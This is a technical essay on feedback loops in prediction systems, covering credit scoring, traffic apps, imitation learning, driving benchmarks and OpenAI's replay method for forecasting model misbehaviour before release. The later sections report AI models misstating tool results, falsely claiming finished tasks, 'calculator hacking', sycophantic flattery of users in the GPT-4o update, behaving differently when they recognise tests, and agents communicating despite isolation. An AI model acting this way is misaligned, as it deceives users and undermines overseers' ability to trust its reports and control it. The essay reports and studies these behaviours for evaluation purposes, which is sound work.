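A lending model can change both the outcomes it predicts and the inputs it receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that predicts each applicant's risk of default from financial records. If the bank charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, the extra cost makes them more likely to default. This changes the outcome for a given input, which machine-learning researchers call *concept shift*. Applicants may also learn which payment patterns lower their predicted risk and adopt them. If this changed only the mix of inputs, it would be what *When Predictions Shape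 Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a *covariate shift*.

Reweighting the old records can correct for a covariate shift but not for a concept shift, because it leaves each record's old outcome unchanged.

Applicants who adapt to a model can cause either kind. According to Fybish and Susnjak, research on this behaviour usually assumes that people change their inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect the behaviour to invalidate the correlations the bank learned. Which view is right depends on what the applicant does. Paying off a debt to improve her score makes her a safer borrower, but moving the debt to an account the bank can't see only makes her look safer.

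To account for the effect of the interest rate, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default from both the applicant's finances and the rate, so that the action becomes an ordinary input to the model. The bank would still need records of similar applicants who paid different rates. Without them, it can't estimate the effect of the rate, just as it can't estimate $\beta$ from passive data.

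Dependence over time is harder to include. The basic theory of such loops assumes that the process has no memory, so a given model produces the same distribution of data whenever someone deploys it. This may be reasonable for drivers leaving a concert, who are gone by the next day, but it is less so for borrowers, because a default stays on their record and affects their next application.

Memory can create patterns that did not exist before. Suppose that successive outcomes are pure noise, and that a service nevertheless publishes the latest outcome as its forecast of the next one. If people act on it in full, each outcome becomes $\beta$ times the previous one plus new noise:

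$$Y_{t+1}=\beta Y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

For $\beta$ between −1 and 1, the long-run squared error of the forecast is $2\sigma^2/(1+\beta)$. It falls from $2\sigma^2$ without feedback to $1.33\sigma^2$ at $\beta=0.5$, where successive outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. The service's own release created this trend, although the service would appear to have detected it. At $\beta=-1.35$, the swings grow by 35 per cent at each step, and the error grows without limit.

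Two booksellers on Amazon produced runaway price growth of this kind in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at about $35, but the two new copies each cost more than a million dollars. Eisen watched the page and worked out the pricing rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

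One round of both rules multiplied the price by

$$0.9983\times1.270589\approx1.268,$$

so it doubled about every three days. It peaked at nearly 23.7 million dollars on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's rule duly produced 134.97. Growth of 26.8 per cent a day would take the price from there back to the peak in 51 days.

Each rule is reasonable if the other price stays fixed. The first seller presumably wanted to undercut its competitor slightly. Eisen guesses that the second had no copy and planned to buy its rival's if a customer ordered, which would explain the markup. Either company could have tested its rule on an archive of competitors' prices and found no fault, because archived prices do not react. The fault was in the product of the two factors, which neither company controlled alone. These were fixed pricing rules, not fitted models,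 so the case is an example of a feedback loop but does not show how often one arises with fitted models.

Somebody eventually noticed the price, but the underlying practice continued. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that, a week after the price collapsed, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while another seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

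### Whether a published forecast can be correct

A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely because people act on it, and a *self-defeating* one makes it less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, so the visitor is more likely to watch it. A service that predicts light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it, which makes the traffic heavier.

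The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reactions of this sort make economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can foresee that too. The argument shows that better statistics alone cannot prevent people's reactions to a forecast from making it wrong. It does not show that every forecast must fail, which would be true only if every possible forecast provoked a reaction that falsified it.

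Twenty years later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton examined false beliefs that come true. In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The example shows that a correct forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster understood the process. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that reactions to a published prediction can confirm a false theory or refute a true one. A model's accuracy after release therefore needs to be interpreted as carefully as its failures.

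Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied directly to Morgenstern in 1954. They asked whether a forecaster who allows for people's reaction to a forecast can publish a number that still comes true. The outcome is a function $F(\hat{y})$ of the published forecast $\hat{y}$, and both lie between 0 and 1. The difference $F(\hat{y})-\hat{y}$ is therefore at least zero when $\hat{y}=0$ and at most zero when $\hat{y}=1$. If $F$ is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the difference must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct after publication.

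The town with two roads has such a forecast. Suppose 40 drivers move from road B to road A for every minute the app shows A to be faster. Publishing the recorded times of 30 and 35 minutes would then move 200 drivers, too many for the forecast to come true. If the app published 31.54 minutes for A and 33.46 for B, about 77 drivers would move, and the actual times would match the forecast. Likewise, in Schmitt's example with $\beta=-1.35$ and full adoption, a forecast of about $0.43H$ is right except for the noise.

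Palacio-Vera stresses that the proof assumes the forecaster knows the whole reaction function $F$, including how much people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist that nobody can find. In his own model, people revise their expectations after each error. A correct forecast can be possible there without full knowledge of $F$ if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers might to avoid a jam.

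Publishing the latest measurements can also fail to find the correct forecast. If the town's app shows yesterday's times each morning, road A is three minutes slower than the other road on the first day, almost ten minutes faster on the second and more than ten minutes slower on the third. The swings grow until all 1,000 drivers switch roads every day.

The continuity condition can also fail, because many services act on thresholds. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and offer help to those with a low chance. Suppose a district helps everyone whose predicted chance is below 50 per cent, and a group of students graduates 40 per cent of the time without help and 70 per cent of the time with it. No single forecast for the group is correct, because any forecast below 50 per cent leads to a graduation rate of 70 per cent,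 and any other forecast leads to a rate of 40 per cent.

Later work narrowed and extended the 1954 result. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a different, statistical standard of accuracy and concludes that accurate predictions are always achievable but often undesirable.

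In the school district example, both could be true. The district could predict 49 per cent for a randomly chosen third of the group and 51 per cent for the rest. The first third would get help, the overall graduation rate would be 50 per cent, and the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average. But the district would be withholding help from two thirds of these students to keep its forecasts accurate. In Merton's example, too, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of no run could each come true, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the forecast of no run.

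### The Lucas critique

Economists found a related problem in the fitted models that governments used to choose policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that their coefficients partly reflect how people make decisions, which changes when people expect a different policy. Even a model that closely fits data from one policy may therefore mispredict the effects of another.

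A standard illustration uses unemployment and inflation. Suppose that unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation varies unpredictably around 2 per cent, so people expect 2 per cent. An economist who fits a line to these years will find that

$$\text{unemployment}=7-0.5\times\text{inflation}.$$

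The line fits well, and it implies that a government could reduce unemployment to 4.5 per cent by holding inflation at 5 per cent. Once people expect 5 per cent inflation, the line moves up to $8.5-0.5\times\text{inflation}$ and unemployment returns to 6 per cent.

Unlike Schmitt, whose passive records contain no variation in the action, the economist has years of data on varying inflation and estimates its short-run effect correctly. The estimate fails because the new policy changes what people expect. A short trial of an AI system could mislead in the same way if it ends before users have time to change their habits.

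Lucas showed that coefficients that were stable in the past may not stay stable under a new policy. How much they change has to be measured. His preferred solution was to model people's aims and constraints, which a new policy would not change. In system identification, this is called a grey-box model, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions about what people want.

### When a passive test is good enough

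If the loop is weak, historical risk may be close enough to deployment risk for practical purposes. Schmitt makes this precise with a bound on the feedback gap. Let $L$ be the most that the error score can change when the outcome changes by one unit. Let $\kappa(H)$ be a limit on how far one unit of action can move the distribution of outcomes, given the history. Then

$$|R_m-R_0|\le L\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\kappa(H)\,|A|\bigr].$$

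The gap is at most the sensitivity of the score multiplied by the average product of an action's size and how strongly outcomes respond to it. The distance between distributions here is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The bound requires a finite $L$. Absolute error has $L=1$, but squared error has no finite $L$ when outcomes are unlimited, because it rises ever more steeply. For the bold forecast, with $\beta=-1.35$ and normally distributed $H$ and noise, the average absolute error on passive data is 0.40. The average size of $H$ is 0.80, so the gap is at most $1.35\times0.80\,m$, or about $1.08\,m$. At an adoption share $m$ of 1 per cent, this is 0.011, less than 3 per cent of the error on passive data, so a passive test is good enough for most purposes. At full adoption, the bound is 1.08 and the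 true gap is 0.75, so the passive test misses most of the error.

An engineer can also use the bound to check whether a ranking still holds. The cautious forecast's absolute error on passive data is 0.32 higher than the bold one's. The two forecasts' bounds add up to less than that difference as long as the adoption share is under about 0.24, so the bold forecast is certain to stay more accurate up to that point. It actually stays more accurate until 0.44, so the bound is safe but somewhat pessimistic.

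The engineer can't estimate $\kappa$ from passive data, for the same reason that she can't estimate $\beta$. She has to get it from an experiment, physical knowledge or experience with a similar release. Without a value for $\kappa$, she can still reduce the gap by limiting the action, for example by capping the size of trades or the number of drivers an app sends down one street. The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so a one-line rule that directs half a city's traffic may have a much larger gap than a neural network that directs a hundred cars.

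The bound covers only one step, so a loop with memory needs a further check. If 90 per cent of a disturbance carries over from each round to the next, an initial effect of one unit adds up to ten units over time. If more than 100 per cent carries over, as it did under the booksellers' rules, even a tiny initial effect grows until something outside the loop stops it.

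## Testing before release by simulation and replay

Engineers can test a system before release even if they don't know how strongly people will react to it. They can score it on recorded cases, replay recorded situations through it, or run it in a simulator that responds to what it does. These tests differ in how much of the feedback loop they include.

Scoring usually requires the fewest resources. A driving program receives camera images recorded during a human's drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the engineer measures how far this path is from the one the human took. The proposed path doesn't affect which images the program receives next, because they all come from the human's drive.

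In a replay, the engineer still gives the system a recorded situation, but judges the new output on its own merits instead of by how closely it matches the recorded one. This suits conversation, where many different answers can be acceptable. The test includes the system's output in that situation, but not any response to that output.

A responsive simulator contains the whole feedback loop, with software in place of people, so the program's output changes its next input. When the program steers left, the simulated car moves left, the next input shows the road from the new position, and simulated drivers nearby brake or make room.

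Some driving tests combine simulation and replay. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, in which the program plans once from recorded observations. The benchmark then moves the car along the plan for a few seconds and checks for collisions, progress and leaving the road, while the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. The survey classes this as an open-loop test because the program never receives the results of its plan. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives the program simulated views from wherever its steering has taken the car, but the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths. In Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, the other vehicles react as well.

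| Test | Do the system's outputs change its later inputs? | Do others respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on recorded cases | No | No |
| Replay of recorded situations | No | No |
| Simulator with recorded traffic | Yes | No |
| Responsive simulator | Yes | Yes, as the simulator's designers modelled them |

### How small errors compound

A self-driving car can end up in situations that its training recordings barely cover, even on an empty road. Suppose its program learned to steer by copying an expert's recorded actions, a method called *imitation learning*. If the car drifts slightly towards the verge, the view from there rarely appears in the recordings, because the expert stayed in the middle. The program has few examples of how to steer back, so it is likely to make another error and drift further.

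Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for an error rate instead of noise. It is the share of the expert's own situations in which the program chooses a different action. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

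$$J_{\text{program}}\le J_{\text{expert}}+\varepsilon T^2 .$$

If errors had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be at most $\varepsilon T$. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, this limit is 1, compared with 100 for the bound above.

A bound of 100 extra errors on a 100-step journey allows every step to go wrong, so it rules nothing out. This worst case can occur if a program copies the expert perfectly except at the first step of each journey, where it drives into a field and can't get out. The program agrees with the expert in 99 of 100 recorded situations, but when it drives by itself it fails for the whole journey.

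Errors spread evenly over the journey do less damage. If the program has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the previous one. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2},$$

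or about 29 for the same numbers. The formula fits a sequence with two possible symbols, in which one error reverses every later prediction until a second error puts it right.

The extra loss is much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose an expert who took over after any single mistake would lose at most $u$ in total because of that mistake. If the program's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that its own driving creates, the extra loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. With $u=5$, this bound is 5 instead of 100. The engineer therefore needs data from the situations that the program's driving creates, but the expert's recordings contain few of them.

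Ross and colleagues collect the missing situations with a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). An expert drives first, and the engineer trains a program on the recordings. The program then drives while the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reaches. The engineer adds these situations and actions to the earlier data, trains a new program on everything, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can take control for some steps, so that a poor program doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

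After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one program in the series provably has an error rate, in the situations it creates itself, close to the best that any single program of the same type could achieve on the situations from all the rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex training objective, one with a single well-defined minimum, which deep neural networks generally lack.

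Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floated in space, so the kart could fall off. A program trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were very similar and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 situations per round, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the program that copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and the recordings included no examples of getting free.

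The gain was smaller for reading handwritten words, where DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Only a small part of each input, the previous letter, came from the program's own output, so its errors could have less effect on later inputs.

DAgger requires letting a faulty program drive. This is harmless in a game, but for public roads the engineer would need a simulator or a human ready to take over. Other road users must also react realistically, because a program that practises among cars that never brake for it will learn little about how to drive among cars that do.

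### Whether recorded-data scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction errors on recorded data could drive very differently. Choosing the recordings and the error measure carefully made the measured error a much better guide to how a model would drive.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that the two kinds of test conflict on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving with its own simulator. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better in the simulator than all the leading learned planners. Most learned planners train by forecasting the human driver's path, and the recorded-data score measures how well they do this. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark,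 likewise found that learned planners excelled on recorded data but struggled in closed-loop simulation. Its explanation is that a simulated drive can reach situations absent from the training data.

A program can also score well on recorded data without any information about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a simple neural network could match the best recorded-data scores using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. This is possible because a car travelling straight ahead will usually still be doing so a second later.

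Wang and colleagues compared published scores for programs that researchers had tested both by replay and in simulation. Among seven programs, distance from the human's path in replay was a poor predictor of the Bench2Drive driving score in simulation. UniAD had the smallest distance error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the best driving score, 65.9. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. The seven pairs of numbers they print give −0.14, but with so few programs neither value is distinguishable from zero.

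NAVSIM's combined score, which is based on the consequences of a path instead of its distance from the human driver's, did much better. Its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 across eight programs. A test on recorded situations can therefore be a useful guide to closed-loop driving if it measures the right things. Of the score's components, progress along the route best predicted the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Nearly all the programs avoided collisions in more than 98 per cent of cases, so that measure did little to separate them.

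The two tests still ranked some programs differently. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM, but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A slightly slow car loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and run out of time. They also cite a penalty for slow driving, although they describe the scoring rules used for these eight programs as counting slow driving separately. Chance may also have contributed, since repeated runs of one program can differ by about 5 points and SafeDrive finished 7 points behind the fourth-place program.

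Recorded traffic can mislead testers about both aggressive and timid driving, because the recorded cars don't react. A car that cuts in front of another looks safe if the other car continues along its recorded path, but a real driver might brake or swerve. A timid car also looks safe, but it may never find a gap in traffic that reacts.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds some of the situations missing from recordings without running a full simulator. The driving program makes a four-second plan from a recorded view, then plans again from artificial views of places where the car could have ended up. The combined score correlated strongly with eight-second closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator, while older measures based on recorded data showed almost no correlation. NAVSIM's second version uses this two-stage approach.

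Recorded-data scores may also be better for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo found in 2025 that recorded-data error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as they enlarged one family of models, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. The nuPlan and Bench2Drive comparisons all use simulated driving as the standard, so a high correlation shows agreement with a simulator, which may differ from real driving.

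### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applies replay to language models. Its method, Deployment Simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in use. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model checks the replies for a fixed list of unwanted behaviours. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that show it.

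After release, the researchers grade real replies the same way and compare the rates. This checks the forecast but not the grader, because a behaviour the grader overlooks would be missing from both rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, among other traffic, so the results may not apply to those conversations.

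Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 behaviours. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, reports that they then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but one day before they looked at the real rates. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not all of them were made before release.

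Across the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. OpenAI puts the largest errors at roughly a factor of ten, although the paper reports one of 21 for GPT-5.4. Four of the 20 behaviours show how much the accuracy varied:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
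|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much less common, but it became three times as common. The simulation did predict the sharp rise in false statements about tools almost exactly.

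OpenAI compared the method with its existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Across three releases, there were only 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

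An even simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same, was harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for all 11, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Still, large changes matter most to a release decision, so a company could reasonably use the simulation to look for them if it checks surprising forecasts in another way.

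Replay can also find behaviours that are not yet on the list. When the researchers replayed conversations through GPT-5.1, an automated search found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. They did this after the model's release, so the result shows only that the method could have given a warning. Replay cannot measure very rare behaviours without the special sampling methods described earlier, and OpenAI does not expect its present method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

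Models are also less likely to recognise a test when it replays a real conversation than when it is invented. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100 per cent of the examples in standard test sets. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

OpenAI also tried the method on agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased one could damage live systems during a test. The researchers had GPT-5.5 continue about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

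With all these aids, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but no rates from actual use, so the method's accuracy for a new agent remains unclear.

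### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because users send different messages after the release. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations recorded with GPT-5.2, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the real rate. Then

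$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{shifted prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{simulation fidelity}} .$$

The second factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so apart from sampling noise, any difference comes from the simulation. The two factors can cancel, so the forecast will look perfect if the simulation halves a rate and the old prompts double it.

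Inaccurate simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For calculator hacking, shifted prompts could therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live service's software, and say they have since fixed this.

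### What a fixed conversation leaves out

Deployment Simulation holds the earlier part of each conversation fixed. In a long conversation, that part includes the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them. The candidate model never has to continue from its own earlier replies, so it is in the same position as a driving program that sees only the expert's journey.

This could hide a large effect. Suppose that a new model flatters the user in 2 per cent of replies when its previous reply was ordinary. If it has just flattered the user, who responds warmly, the chance that it will do so again is 90 per cent. In a long conversation, the share of flattering replies settles at

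$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.10}\approx 17\%.$$

If the old model never flattered anyone, a replay of its conversations would forecast 2 per cent, which would be too low by a factor of about eight even with a perfect simulation and unlimited conversations.

OpenAI's evidence that simulation fidelity was the larger source of error partly answers this objection. The conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 contained its own earlier replies and its users' reactions, so replaying them included some of what the forecast had left out, and the rates changed by a factor of at most about 2.5. An effect as strong as the one in the flattery example would have shown up in this comparison if it had involved one of the 20 behaviours. The researchers also report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

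This evidence covers the replacement of one chat model by a similar one. The researchers collected the GPT-5.4 conversations between one and three weeks after release, too early to see habits that take months to form. For encouragement of harmful emotional dependence, which might develop slowly, the forecast was 10.6 in 100,000 and the real rate was 32.1. The split suggests that shifted prompts don't explain all of this gap, but we can't tell from it how the rate would change after a year.

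A larger product change could also bring new kinds of messages. If a company gives its chatbot access to users' email, old conversations will contain no requests to reply to an email from the bank. The paper warns against treating its results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. This increase in error is modest for prompts two or three years old, which suggests that ordinary chat changes slowly enough for replay to remain useful.

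*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours associated with agents and tools than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment behaviours, which include those six, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's in ways unrelated to the dataset's age. Still, the result fits the expectation that replay works worst where the product has changed most.

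Replaying each conversation separately also excludes effects between agents. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had communicated with one another in a test meant to isolate them. If one agent's message can change what another does, the number of agents running together is part of the operating point, and testing one agent at a time does not cover deployments where several run together.

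### The GPT-4o release

A test with real users can still miss a problem that nobody measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

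OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before this release. Scores on prepared test sets generally looked good, and users in small live trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive response from users.

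By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could tell that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The live trials also used these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. People can prefer a flattering answer, so training on their approval could both make the model more sycophantic and improve its trial results.

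A replay could have revealed flattery in individual replies if the researchers had graded for it. It would have revealed less about how months of flattery affect a person. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

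OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when live trials look good. The new tests address a known problem. Giving more weight to expert testers may also help with problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, though it would cause some false alarms.

### Simulated users are fitted models too

A responsive simulator could include later turns, changing habits and other agents, but its designers must decide how the simulated people respond. Like the model of the whole navigation process, the simulated people are empirical models that the designers must fit before the release whose effects they want to predict.

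The choice of simulated people can affect which system scores highest. The highest-scoring planner in nuPlan's closed-loop tests used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a car follows the one in front, and the simulated cars around it used a similar formula. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that this may have given the planner an unfair advantage, since the traffic behaved much as the planner assumed. *DriveE2E* uses recorded traffic, partly because reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic, but recorded cars don't react to the system being tested.

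A language model that simulates a chatbot's user would have a similar problem. It could learn from past conversations how people write and what they ask for, but its response to the new product would be a guess unless those conversations included something similar.

In the invented town with two roads, the simulator would need an estimate of how many drivers change road for each minute of savings the app shows. Suppose the developers guess ten. The app shows road A to be five minutes faster, so 50 simulated drivers move there. Road A is still three minutes faster, and the app passes the test. If the real number is 40, as in the earlier example, 200 drivers move and road A becomes the slower road.

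The developers could make better use of the simulator by varying the number of drivers who change road for each minute saved. They would find that the app's recommendation is right if that number is below 25 and wrong if it is above. They would then know to measure the number precisely enough to tell which side of 25 it falls on. To do that, they have to show the predictions to some drivers and count how many change road.

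## Measuring the feedback with randomised and staged release

If the app in the invented town shows every driver the same predictions, its developers will struggle to tell how many drivers it influences. The predictions follow the traffic, which depends on things like the weather and school holidays that also affect drivers directly. The developers have to change some predictions at random, so that the changes are unrelated to anything else that affects drivers.

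### From a random change to β

In passive data, the action $A$ in Schmitt's model, $Y=\mu(H)+\beta A+\varepsilon$, is always zero. After an ordinary release it varies, but the system computes it from the history $H$, so its effect is mixed with $\mu(H)$. Suppose the operator adds a random perturbation $\nu$ with mean zero, so that $A=a(H)+\nu$. The perturbation is unrelated to the history and to the noise, so it can affect the outcome only through $\beta$:

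$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\nu)=\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(\nu).$$

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives $\beta$, even if the engineer has a poor model of $\mu$. The town's developers could proceed as follows:

1. They choose what to perturb and what to measure. Here they perturb the time saving that the app shows for road A, which is normally five minutes, and measure which road each driver takes.
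2. They randomise it. Each morning, a coin toss for each user decides whether the app shows a saving of four minutes or six.
3. They record both the intended saving and the one the app displayed. Without both numbers, they can't separate the random part from what the predictor would have shown anyway.
4. They regress the later outcome on the perturbation. If each extra minute raises the share of users on road A by 4 percentage points, 40 in every 1,000 drivers change road per minute.
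5. They use this estimate to predict the result at the planned adoption share. At full adoption, an estimate of 40 would warn them that the app will make road A the slower road.

The number of observations depends on the size of the perturbation. If the outcome noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has standard deviation $\sigma_\nu$, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ independent observations is about

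$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\nu\times\text{standard error}}\right)^2 .$$

With outcome noise of 0.5 and perturbations of 0.1, a standard error of 0.02 on $\beta$ needs $(0.5/0.002)^2$, or 62,500 observations. If the operator halves the perturbation to disturb users less, the number quadruples to 250,000.

Many decisions need less precision. The bold and cautious forecasts described earlier change places at full adoption if $\beta$ is below −0.6. If the true value is −1.35, about 280 observations give a standard error of 0.3, which is usually enough to show that $\beta$ is below −0.6.

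Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, suggest setting each perturbation to $+e$ or $-e$ by coin toss when the harm depends only on the largest change any user sees. Spreading the perturbations evenly between those limits would give a third of the variance and so require three times as many observations, but it would reveal more about the response to intermediate changes.

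### Detecting feedback from unknown sources

Wager and colleagues designed their method for large systems in which so many predictors feed into one another that nobody can list every path by which a prediction might affect its own inputs. Their example is a search engine that predicts whether a result is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine displays likely news more prominently, those results get more clicks, which makes them look even more like news.

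Their outcome is therefore the system's own next prediction. If random noise in today's prediction changes tomorrow's, there must be feedback, whatever path it took. Switching the predictor off for a while would test for feedback more directly, but other software may depend on it, and it may be unclear what that software should do without it.

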